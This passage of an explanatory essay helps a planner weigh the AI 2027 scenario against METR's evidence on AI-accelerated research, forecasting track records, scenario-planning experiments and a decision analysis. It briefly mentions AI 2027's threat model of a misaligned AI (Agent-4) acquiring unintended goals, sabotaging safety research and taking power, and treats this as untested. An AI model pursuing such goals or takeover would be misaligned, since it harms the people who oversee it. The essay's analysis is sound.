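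Better algorithms in turn need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra's simple model gives the two equal weight, so progress on algorithms is proportional to the square root of their product. With the same computing power, tripling the pace therefore takes nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find, and Cotra's final guess is that AI now multiplies the labour of Anthropic's researchers by about ten. Staff informally put it at about twelve. Both numbers are uncertain, and employees who like their tools may exaggerate, but they are far above the uplift of 2 that Kokotajlo had assumed for coding in August.

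Outsiders can't check much of this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep information from other AI developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and that including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4.

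If 1.4 is right and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast. That is around the top of the range that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected this year, which *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports as 1.15 to 1.3. But Mowshowitz argues that looking only at publicly available models understates the acceleration. Their scores are consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models are not.

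The tests also favour clearly specified tasks that a computer can mark. In an Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) describe METR's worry that progress on messier work may not have accelerated as much. METR's researchers disagreed about some of the findings. They understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's staff described "signs of life".

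So the official should probably believe that AI has noticeably sped up AI research, but treat the exact size of the speedup as uncertain. The claim that AI 2027 is five months too slow depends on that figure.

### Behind and ahead at once

In August the AI Futures Project thought the world was moving at 70–90% of the pace in AI 2027, and in November it thought the world was five months ahead of the scenario. Both estimates can be true, partly because they cover different things. The August figure averages how far revenue, computing power, test scores and other measures had moved since the scenario began, while the November figure concerns how much AI is currently speeding up AI research. That speedup can be ahead of the scenario even if the other measures have lagged since the start. If it stays ahead, those measures could catch up and overtake the scenario.

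The team also changed its mind about how much AI was speeding up AI research. In February it had estimated that this uplift was increasing at only about 17% of the predicted rate, and in August the figure was still far below those for the other measures. Part of the reason was that the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. By November, uplift had gone from AI 2027's worst measure to the one on which the world was ahead of the scenario. AI tools improved in those three months, but METR had also seen data that the team had not. If METR is right, the August grade for uplift was probably too low.

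The team's new dates also deserve some caution. To forecast the superhuman AI researcher, the team kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date in those futures was February 2027. But fewer than 4 in 100 simulated futures met that condition, even with Kokotajlo's settings, and a model that matches the present only in such rare cases may be wrong about what follows. The team tried to work out why its model had failed but reached no strong conclusion.

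It also used simpler methods. A straight-line extension of recent progress in "research taste" (skill at choosing what to investigate) gave July or September 2027. Extending employees' own reports of uplift gave mid-2028. The range from February 2027 to mid-2028 reflects the team's uncertainty better than any single date, and the whole range falls before the official's deadline.

### How the probability forecasts did

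Forecasters who worked with numbers alone have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress, some of them by a lot. Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose estimates of extinction risk Narayanan and Kapoor discussed, also forecast whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, so their Brier scores were about 0.95 and 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. One question can't show that either group was badly calibrated, but later results point the same way.

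The AI Digest, a website that explains AI, ran a survey at the start of 2025 in which 421 people forecast the year's progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed the results with the AI Futures Project:

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
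| Cybench, tasks from professional hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most of the tests but much worse on revenue. Some of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave them an old starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold. Even with the correct starting figure, tripling would have given only $19 billion.

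The survey's respondents weren't a typical group. Most had heard of it through the AI Digest's newsletter or social media, and half expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Although AI progressed quickly in the year they were forecasting, those who expected this by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Accuracy in forecasting next year's test scores may therefore be weak evidence that someone is right about AGI.

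The LEAP panel, which includes experts, superforecasters and members of the public, predicted slower progress. Todd, who joined it in August 2025, was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel but predicted a FrontierMath score of only 32% for the end of 2026. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the average forecast, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most of the panel expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and it passed that mark in April.

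Superforecasters also thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public most underestimated what AI could do, experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. A forecaster who assumed that whatever company leaders promised within six months would take six to eighteen months would have done well. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

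Todd ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts of this period. Although the scenario was aggressive, its revenue forecast was too low. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Nobody has fairly compared scenarios with probability forecasts, which would require both to cover the same questions and be made on the same day. The closest comparison is between AI 2027 and the AI Digest survey. Both were too high on SWE-bench, at 85% and 88%, though for dates six months apart. AI 2027 was much closer on revenue, but it was published a few months later, when its authors knew more about how fast sales were growing. The large gap in accuracy is between people who followed AI closely and people who didn't, whether or not they wrote a scenario.

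### Earlier scenarios

Kokotajlo's August 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, is the main reason many people took AI 2027 seriously. It covered five years, long enough to be checked against events. Kokotajlo correctly predicted export controls on chips, very expensive training runs, and chatbots becoming an ordinary part of life. Some of his predictions were too slow. He expected AI to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was playing at a strong human level by late 2022. He also gave AI propaganda a large role, but it has been less effective than he feared.

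Kokotajlo has warned readers not to expect AI 2027 to be as accurate as his 2021 story, which mostly followed ordinary growth in AI and its effects on society and never had to predict an intelligence explosion. He thinks it would be a huge achievement if AI 2027 looked as accurate in 2029 as the 2021 story did when AI 2027 came out.

*Situational Awareness*, a long essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, is another forecast people often mention. It calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and relies on trends much more openly than either of Kokotajlo's stories. Aschenbrenner noted that OpenAI's annualised revenue had gone from $1 billion to $2 billion in six months. If it kept doubling at that rate, he wrote, it would reach about $10 billion by late 2024 or early 2025. Actual annualised revenue was only about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024. But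 extending the same trend to December 2025 gives about $25 billion, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. The trend was a good guide over nearly two years, although it looked badly wrong after ten months.

The same caution applies to grading AI 2027, because a forecast that looks a third too slow or too fast at one moment can be close to right a year later.

### How much the grades prove

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, so they decided which sentences counted as predictions and how much weight each received. They published their data and chose a method that lowered their score, which is reassuring, but an outsider might have picked different sentences. A panel of judges who hadn't written the scenario, working from a list fixed in advance, would grade it more reliably.

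The predictions are also less numerous than they seem, because many rise and fall together. If investors are enthusiastic about AI, companies buy more chips, train larger models and receive higher valuations. When n predictions have an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. For 15 predictions with a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), this is 15/8, or about two. AI 2027 has passed something closer to a few tests than to fifteen.

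The changes of opinion since METR's report overlap in the same way. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several prominent people who brought their predicted dates forward, including the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It also notes that many sceptics remain. The official shouldn't count each change of mind as separate evidence for AI 2027, since many of these people were reacting to one report about one company.

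People tend to remember the scenarios that came true. If 200 people had written detailed stories about AI in 2021 and 2% of them had done well by luck, four would now seem prescient and the other 196 would be forgotten. *What 2026 Looks Like* could be one of the lucky ones. This is less of a concern for AI 2027, which became famous before anyone could grade it. A second success by the same author would be much harder to attribute to chance, but Kokotajlo's second success is only partial so far.

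Comparisons with other forecasts also somewhat favor AI 2027, because *Introducing AI 2027* had presented it as a fast scenario, while most other forecasters gave medians. AI then moved quickly, so the fastest forecast was likely to look the most accurate, whether or not its reasons were good. A grade of 75% was not a failure, because the authors had expected events to run slower than the story.

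The most important part of AI 2027 cannot yet be compared with events. It predicts that once AI automates AI research, progress will keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats this prediction separately from the claim that automation is coming soon. Davidson now thinks full automation is much closer than he had believed, but he is only moderately more confident that it would lead to an intelligence explosion.

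He divides the feedback loop into three parts. Better AI has to provide more research labour, the labour has to produce more research overall, and the research has to produce better AI. METR's findings are strong evidence for the first part, because a moderate improvement in AI led to a large increase in labour. They are weaker evidence for the second. A doubling of progress rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would stop any acceleration, but the shortage could still become serious later, when AI produces far more ideas than the available chips can test. On the third part, some recent progress may have come from new training methods that made AI easier to improve, rather than from extra research.

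None of this tests whether AI will acquire goals its makers didn't intend, sabotage safety research or take power. AI 2027 was roughly right about OpenAI's revenue, but that doesn't justify an official's trust in its account of a misaligned Agent-4.

### The story or the trends

AI 2027 might have done well because its authors wrote a story, extended trends carefully, or knew a great deal about AI. The evidence so far supports the last two explanations. Most of its measurable successes concern revenue, computing power and time horizons, all of which were already growing steadily in April 2025. People who took the survey without writing a story made many of the same accurate predictions and shared one of its errors.

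Trends can also show acceleration without a detailed scenario. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted held-back data. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence that progress had accelerated. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A planner using this method would have seen that a straight-line forecast was too slow, without needing a theory about what AI companies would do next.

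The best argument for the story in AI 2027 is its account of why progress would accelerate. Someone who only extended the trends of 2024 had no particular reason to expect AI to be doing much of the work of AI research by late 2026. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expected this and organised the whole plot around it. But their expectation rested on a theory about how AI affects research, which they also put into their numerical models and which Davidson and Cotra had modelled without writing scenarios.

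AI 2027 forecast AI's contribution to research more accurately than the numerical model its authors built afterwards, even though they built the model with more data and more care. This may have been partly luck. In April 2025 they overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers. They later decided the estimate was too high and lowered their forecasts, but AI's contribution then grew much faster than they expected, so the original overestimate left the story closer to the truth.

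Predictions about what governments, companies and spies will choose to do, which depend most on the story, have been less accurate. By mid-2026, China had apparently not gathered its researchers around a single company, and the leading American company had no long lead over its rivals. The next major event of this kind in AI 2027 is the theft of the best American model in February 2027.

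## What scenarios do to decisions and to the events they describe

If Chinese spies haven't stolen the best American model by the end of February 2027, AI 2027 will have missed a major prediction. The scenario may still have helped the official, for example by leading her to buy quick security measures while she waits for her full programme. An accurate forecast can also change nothing if nobody with a budget uses it. So to find out whether scenarios help planners, researchers have to compare what people decide with and without them.

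### Experiments with scenario planners

Researchers have seldom tested whether scenario planning changes managers' judgement. Companies and governments had used it for half a century, but Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier experiments on the question, all of which studied students.

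*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded as a gain or as a loss. Someone with this bias might back a plan that saves 200 of 600 jobs but reject one that loses 400 of them. Scenario planning reduced the bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional strategy tools did, but according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated that quality themselves.

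In the other two experiments, which measured confidence, business students became less sure of their forecasts after using scenarios, while psychology students became more sure. Only the experiment with psychology students had a control group.

Phadnis and colleagues ran day-long workshops at American transport agencies that were deciding what to build over the next 30 years. The participants were professionals, including heads of freight companies and government planners. Each expert judged a list of possible investments, then received one scenario at random, discussed it with others who had the same one, and judged the investments again. In the afternoon, everyone saw all the scenarios and judged the investments a final time.

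In the last of three studies, 27 experts chose how to fund 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings. These are their 351 choices before and after seeing several scenarios:

| Way of investing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| Second option | 15% | 15% |
| Third option | 12% | 23% |
| Set money aside for that kind of infrastructure (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

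This is some of the best evidence that scenarios change professional decisions, but it has several weaknesses. The study had no control group, so nobody can tell whether a day of discussing freight with knowledgeable colleagues would have had the same effect. The questionnaire identified the more flexible options, and this may have hinted at the answer the organisers wanted. The statistical test treated the 351 choices as independent, though only 27 people made them. The study also didn't measure whether the flexible choices were better, and a port that keeps its options open for ten years may go without a new rail line during that time.

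In the second study, at an ocean port, experts changed 71% of their judgements after working with a single scenario, and the changes tended to follow that scenario. When an expert's group had voted an investment useful in the scenario, 63% of the changed judgements became more favourable, compared with 47% across all investments. When the group had voted it wasteful, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% overall. An official who reads only AI 2027 will therefore probably come to favour measures that would help in that scenario, such as guarding model files, over preparing for a world where public models catch up.

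Seeing all the scenarios didn't make the port's experts less confident. They changed about 70% of their judgements, but many replaced one firm opinion with another, and their average confidence stayed at 81%.

Whoever runs a scenario workshop can also influence its result. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* reports that giving managers and students real but one-sided information beforehand can dramatically alter the futures they imagine.

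*Overcoming strategic persistence* describes an experiment in which players of a business simulation had to abandon a strategy that had stopped working. Analysing several scenarios helped them switch, mainly because it helped them believe in a new strategy. The game's designers knew that switching was correct, but our official doesn't know whether she should abandon her programme.

### After the workshop

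Field studies provide little evidence about the effects of scenario planning after a project ends. *Scenario planning for climate adaptation and management* (2024) combines four earlier reviews covering 112 case studies, though some cases may appear twice. The studies most often reported learning, with participants better understanding the problems they faced and one another's views. In one review of 23 cases, fewer than half tracked any results, usually only while the project was still running. Evaluations found some short-term effects, but the evidence on long-term effects was inconclusive.

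Some of those workshops also lacked people with the power to act on the results, such as large landowners. *Looking back on looking forward*, a review for the European Environment Agency, recommends involving policymakers while scenarios are being written, partly because this makes the results more credible.

Organisations can write scenarios and then ignore them. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of climate scenarios in the public reports of 24 major Australian companies. Many of the companies treated the exercise as box-ticking, and only some showed concrete changes in investment or risk management.

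A scenario can also influence an organisation after its leaders have rejected it. In 2005 the new director of NASA's Johnson Space Center asked for a twenty-year strategy. A team from outside the leadership wrote three futures, including one in which the centre connected NASA with commercial and foreign partners. At a retreat in 2006, the centre's leaders dismissed these scenarios, many of them because they thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and wrote more familiar ones. Yet the centre later formed alliances with industry and created a chief technologist's post, and a study of the episode credits the scenarios with starting the change. One of the study's two authors had worked at NASA for more than thirty years, and so had unusual access but also a personal interest in the account. Private companies were also learning to fly to orbit in those years, which might have changed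 the leaders' minds anyway.

### Whether officials use probabilities

Forecasters can show how accurate their probabilities are, but this hasn't persuaded many officials to use them. From 2010 to 2020, American intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market, where staff used points to trade shares in future events. If a share that paid 100 points when North Korea tested a nuclear weapon traded at 60, that price implied about a 60% chance of a test. According to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022), some 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts. One insider estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited those forecasts.

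The market may have deserved more attention. Stastny and Lehner, in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared it with 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and found it significantly more accurate. But the reports' forecasts were in words, so other analysts had to guess what probabilities the writers meant, which may have caused some of the error. Mandel (2019) disputes the conclusion in *Too soon to tell*.

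The agencies also sponsored the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. The project's forecasts were more accurate than the market's, but when Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals, none knew of any attempt to include those forecasts in a finished report.

In those interviews, 60% of the professionals gave answers that pointed to bureaucratic politics. For example, a market gives a junior analyst's guess as much weight as a senior expert's, and no agency wanted to run the system permanently. Answers from 56% pointed to a lack of interest in probabilities, and answers from 48% pointed to officials not knowing how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8% thought the tools were too hard to use or understand. These figures are rough because the interviewers mainly asked how to make future forecasting projects last, then sorted the answers by cause.

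*Why forecasting fails decision makers*, an essay by a former spending policy lead at the UK Treasury, argues that numbers are useful mainly for revealing when two people in the same meeting are 40 percentage points apart. The author worked with ministers who couldn't read a graph properly, and says that a minister's staff will probably send back a memo containing a raw percentage as too technical. This is one person's experience, and the author had struggled to get funding for training officials while forecasting platforms received millions.

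Officials may also have a good reason to ignore a bare probability. As Sarma and colleagues pointed out, officials can't tell from it what their own choices would change. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a theft that would do $1 billion of damage, and an official's programme to prevent it costs $100 million. If the programme cuts the chance to 5%, it prevents an average of $150 million in damage and is worth buying, but if it cuts the chance only to 19%, it prevents an average of $10 million and isn't.

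A scenario can help here because it describes how the theft happens, which shows where someone could stop it. The superforecaster Michael Story, quoted in IFP's *Can policymakers trust forecasters*, recalls that Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, found explanations of how Covid spread more useful than forecasts of case numbers. But an explanation can be wrong, and the error is harder to notice without forecasts.

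Perry World House (2022), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, recommends giving officials context along with each crowd forecast. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* favours the conditional forecasts that Sarma and colleagues also want. These can mislead too, because governments tend to act when they are already in danger. Here are 100 invented futures for the official's programme:

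| | Programme funded | Programme not funded |
|---|---|---|
| Spies are very active | 20 thefts in 40 futures (50%) | 7 thefts in 10 futures (70%) |
| Spies are less active | 1 theft in 10 futures (10%) | 8 thefts in 40 futures (20%) |
| All futures | 21 thefts in 50 futures (42%) | 15 thefts in 50 futures (30%) |

The programme reduces theft whether or not spies are active. But an honest forecaster who is asked only for the chance of theft if the programme is funded and if it isn't will answer 42% and 30%, which makes the programme look harmful. The official should ask for separate figures at each level of threat, or ask the forecaster to imagine that a coin toss decides the funding.

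### What AI 2027 has changed

Vice President JD Vance said in a 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read AI 2027. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and he worried that China might not pause too and that Americans would end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

The interview shows that AI 2027 got the vice president's attention, but not that it changed any of his decisions. He was already sceptical of caution in February 2025, two months before the scenario came out, when he told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The scenario might have made him take loss of control more seriously, or given him a vivid example of what he already feared about China, or done neither.

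The AI 2027 tabletop exercises could provide better evidence, because they require congressional staffers and AI researchers to make decisions. The games held before publication had between 200 and 350 places in all. If the organisers had asked every player to divide an imaginary security budget before and after the game, they would have a larger sample than the freight workshops did. A follow-up six months later could ask what each player had done differently at work.

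Nobody seems to have publicly traced a law, budget or executive order to AI 2027. It may still have had influence, since officials rarely cite a story as the reason for a policy, and a staffer may carry an idea into a bill without remembering its source. The most convincing evidence would be differing drafts from before and after an official read the scenario, and a memo explaining the change.

### How a forecast changes what it predicts

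Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about people can affect what it predicts. A self-fulfilling forecast makes the predicted event more likely. For example, a rumour that a healthy bank will fail can ruin it, because customers rush to withdraw their money. A self-defeating forecast makes the event less likely, as a warning of a theft can when it leads a company to change its locks.

Moore's Law was partly self-fulfilling. It began as Gordon Moore's observation about how quickly computer chips were improving, and the industry then used it as a baseline for its plans. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore's explanation that companies knew they would "fall behind" if they didn't keep pace with it. They think forecasts of artificial general intelligence could work similarly, because optimistic dates attract money and talent. For example, investors who expect it by 2027 may pay for the data centres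 needed to build it by then.

Saffron Huang, a co-founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on AI governance, made a related objection soon after AI 2027 came out. She argued that AI 2027 made its scenario more likely, though its authors said they didn't want it to happen, by presenting frightening outcomes as unavoidable and obscuring the points where people could act. Other critics worry about the race with China. China doesn't stop in either ending of AI 2027, so a reader could easily conclude that an American pause would be reckless, even though its authors were at least as worried about what Agent-4 would do.

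Whether such a story encourages racing depends on what governments want. Suppose that Washington and Beijing each value the possible outcomes like this (invented figures):

| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **We race** | 7 | 4 |

If p is the chance that the other side races, holding back is worth 10(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 7(1 − p) + 4p. Holding back is better as long as p is below 3/7, or about 43%. A government that puts the chance at 35% will hold back. If a gripping story about a race raises its estimate to 50%, it will race, and the other side will see this and race too. The story will then look accurate, although a story about mutual restraint could have come true in the same way.

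Now suppose each government thinks winning the race alone is worth 12 instead of 7. Racing is then better whatever the other side does, so the story makes no difference to the choice. There is good reason to fear Huang's effect if leaders would prefer a deal when they could trust each other, but little reason if they value winning this highly, because they would race without any encouragement.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues hoped for the opposite effect. They wanted AI 2027 to start a conversation about how to steer towards a better future, and so help prevent the events it describes. They told critics that it shows an incompetent government influenced by corporate lobbyists, not what they think a competent one would do. They promised a version with a competent government, which AI 2040 describes. This is a reasonable answer, but AI 2040 appeared 15 months after AI 2027, and some readers of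 the first scenario may not have seen it. If Richard Ngo's objection is right, even AI 2040 reinforces the idea of a race.

### Scoring a warning that worked

Suppose the chance of a theft would be 40% if nobody took warnings seriously. For every ten points of risk a forecaster announces, companies add enough security to cut the chance by three points. If she announces 40%, the true chance falls to 28%, and she will look too pessimistic. To be accurate, she has to allow for this reaction and announce about 31%, since that warning cuts the risk by about nine points, to 31%. But companies are then less well protected than they would be if she had announced 40%.

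So the most accurate forecast may not be the most useful one. That doesn't justify exaggerating, since companies that notice will stop listening. A forecaster can avoid the conflict by publishing both the 40% that assumes nobody reacts and the 28% she expects once people do. Only the 28% can be scored directly, but readers can see why she included the 40%.

A warning that people acted on can look the same afterwards as a false alarm. Before the year 2000, engineers warned that many computers would misread the new date, and governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Few serious failures followed. Many people concluded that the warnings were exaggerated, while many engineers concluded that the repairs had worked. Countries such as Italy and South Korea had prepared much less and also had few problems, which supports the sceptics. However, they used some software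 that others had already repaired.

The same argument could break out over AI 2027 if March 2027 arrives with no report of a stolen model. These are four possible explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The warning worked | Companies tightened security because of AI 2027 or similar warnings, and spies tried and failed |
| A theft was never likely | Spies made few serious attempts, even against badly protected companies |
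| The theft is only late | Attempts are increasing and security has hardly improved |
| The theft is still secret | Investigators later find copied files, or a rival's model improves suddenly without enough chips to explain it |

The first explanation already looks doubtful, because in August 2026 the leading companies' security was still behind the level described in the scenario. The warning could deserve credit for protecting the models only if security improved sharply over the following months.

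It is harder to tell whether AI 2027 has encouraged a race, because we can't observe what U.S. officials would have done without it. The timing of decisions can help. The scenario was published in April 2025, so it didn't cause policies adopted before then. If American and Chinese policy hardened just after a new export control or model release, that event is a more likely cause than the scenario.

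A variant of the randomised experiment on readers' probability estimates could test part of the effect directly. Researchers could write two versions of a new scenario that differ only in whether China also slows down when America does. They would randomly assign policy staff to read one version or neither, then ask how likely China is to race and whether they would support a pause. Huang's worry has some basis if people who read the version in which China keeps racing think a race more likely, and support a pause less, than people who read neither. If they support a pause more, the authors' hope has some basis. The researchers would need to ask again months later, because officials don't usually make policy on the day they read a scenario.

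## How to weigh a scenario when making a plan

The official can't wait for that experiment, because she has to set her budget this month. Her programme will finish at the end of 2028, and her contractors have offered to finish it a year earlier for more money. After reading AI 2027, she finds the offer tempting. She could check whether the scenario gives her a good reason to accept it in six steps:

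1. Pick out the scenario's essential claims and turn them into precise questions.
2. Write down a probability for each before rereading the story.
3. Change the probability only for evidence.
4. Write at least one rival story in equal detail.
5. Compare the possible plans in each future.
6. Name the signposts that would change the plan.

### From a story to a question

The essential claim for this choice is that AI will greatly speed up AI research before the end of 2028, since a theft would then do the most damage. Her advisers could disagree about whether this has come true, because "greatly" is vague. One might say it already has, because AI seems to be making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, while another might say that 1.7 times isn't "greatly".

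*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) recommends the "clairvoyance test" for forecasting questions. A question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. "Will I fall in love?" fails, but a question about marrying a named person within a year passes. The official might ask, "Before 1 January 2029, will AI make progress at a leading American AI company at least five times as fast as it would be without AI?" She should also name the companies and choose three judges who can see their data, because a company could reach that speed without outsiders knowing.

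Call the worlds where the answer is yes "fast" and all the others "slow". A slow world can still have superhuman AI in 2030.

Suppose she starts with an estimate of 10%, based only on what she knew in April 2025 and a base rate she can defend. She writes down the figure and her reasons before rereading AI 2027, because afterwards she couldn't tell how much of her estimate came from the plot. If she remembers the plot too well, she can ask a colleague who hasn't read it to make a separate estimate.

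### Updating on evidence

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence in fast worlds ÷ chance of the evidence in slow worlds).

Suppose she thinks METR had a 50% chance of finding faster progress at Anthropic by now in a fast world, and a 10% chance in a slow one. The finding is five times as likely in a fast world, so her odds of being in one rise from 1:9 to 5:9, which is a probability of 5/14, or about 36%.

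Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so she would still end up at 36% if the finding had a 4% chance in fast worlds and 0.8% in slow ones. She therefore can't tell how much to change her mind just from the fact that METR's report surprised nearly everyone, including the AI 2027 team.

The existence of AI 2027 is very weak evidence that AI progress will be fast, because a skilled writer could have produced it whether progress was going to be fast or slow. If such a story had a 90% chance of appearing in a fast world and an 80% chance in a slow one, reading it would raise a planner's probability of a fast world from 10% to only 11%. The data in its footnotes and supplements deserve more weight, as long as she hadn't already used them to choose her 10%. Its authors' beliefs also count for something, since some of these people have good forecasting records, but she can learn those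 beliefs from their published median forecasts without reading the scenario.

She also has to look for evidence on the other side. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. If that result had a 60% chance in fast worlds and a 90% chance in slow ones, she multiplies her odds by two thirds. They fall from 5:9 to 10:27, a probability of 27%.

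Counting the same evidence twice would greatly distort her estimate. If she multiplied her odds by five for METR's report, and by five again for a researcher who changed his mind because of it, her probability would rise from 10% to 74%.

A good argument is harder to fit into this scheme, because it isn't an observation. She might realise from reading *AI 2027* that AI could do AI research, which she had never considered. In that case her 10% was badly chosen, and she should set it again and write the new reason beside it. She shouldn't raise it just because the later chapters felt real. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptics were typically unmoved by theoretical arguments but said they would update on real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. That approach is a good way to avoid being swayed by stories, but it can make people respond too late when the theory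 is right.

### Writing the rival story

The official now has a detailed picture of a future in which AI changes the world quickly, and hardly any picture of one in which it does so slowly. To sketch the slow one, she could start from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Narayanan and Kapoor published in the same month as AI 2027. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species. The essay is an argument rather than a month-by-month story, so she has to work out the sequence of events herself.

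Her story might go like this. By the summer of 2027, AI systems can do almost any task that a computer can mark, but they are still poor at choosing which experiments to run. Companies don't have enough chips to test most of the systems' ideas, and research levels off at about twice its old pace. That autumn, a public model matches the secret models of the previous spring. In March 2028, spies bribe a contractor and copy a leading model, which saves their country four months of work. Meanwhile, the official's rushed programme has so annoyed engineers that a fifth of them have moved to companies with laxer rules.

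A planner who writes a rival scenario with slower AI progress has to account for the same evidence as AI 2027. She can't ignore METR's report, for example, but she can treat the faster progress as a single jump that didn't lead to another. If she can make the known facts fit only by adding several strange coincidences, that is some evidence that slow progress is less likely than she thought.

When she has finished her story, she should estimate the probability again. She made up the bribed contractor, so he isn't evidence, and her answer should still be about 27%. If it has dropped to 15%, she should look for the reason. Perhaps she remembered a real obstacle while writing, such as the shortage of chips. But if she can't name a reason, her own story has probably swayed her, and AI 2027 may have done the same in the other direction.

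Planners can produce more scenarios by changing one assumption at a time. For example, the AI Futures Project suggests asking what happens if AI takes longer and China has time to build its own chip supply chain. A theft in 2031 could then be more damaging than one in 2027 because the thief would have the chips to run a stolen AI model, so slower AI progress isn't automatically safer.

### Comparing the plans

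The official has three options. She can wait, keeping to the present schedule. She can prepare now, paying an extra $10 million to finish a year early. Or she can prepare in stages, paying $4 million to keep contractors and vetted staff on standby and rushing only if a signpost appears.

These figures are invented. In a fast world, thefts cause $200 million in damage if she waits and $40 million if she prepares now. Preparing now also costs an extra $10 million, for a total of $50 million.

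If she prepares in stages, the result in a fast world depends on when the signpost appears. Suppose it appears in time in 80% of fast worlds, and she loses the $4 million, the $10 million and $40 million of damage, or 54 in all. In the other 20% it appears late, the damage is $140 million, and she loses 154. The average is

0.8 × 54 + 0.2 × 154 = 74.

The table gives her losses in millions of dollars. The last four columns show the average loss for different probabilities of a fast world.

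| Plan | Fast world | Slow world | At 2% | At 10% | At 15% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 200 | 0 | **4** | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Prepare in stages | 74 | 4 | 5.4 | **11** | **14.5** | 25 |
| Prepare now | 50 | 10 | 10.8 | 14 | 16 | **22** |

If p is the probability of a fast world, waiting loses 200p on average, preparing in stages loses 74p + 4(1 − p), and preparing now loses 50p + 10(1 − p). Waiting and preparing in stages are equally good when

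200p = 4 + 70p, so p = 4/130, or about 3%.

Preparing in stages and preparing now are equally good when

4 + 70p = 10 + 40p, so p = 6/30, or 20%.

She should therefore wait if the probability is below about 3%, prepare in stages if it is between 3% and 20%, and prepare now if it is higher. Arguing over whether the probability is 10% or 15% is a waste of time, because both figures lead to the same plan. But if a story raised her estimate from 10% to 30% without any evidence, she would prepare now instead of in stages.

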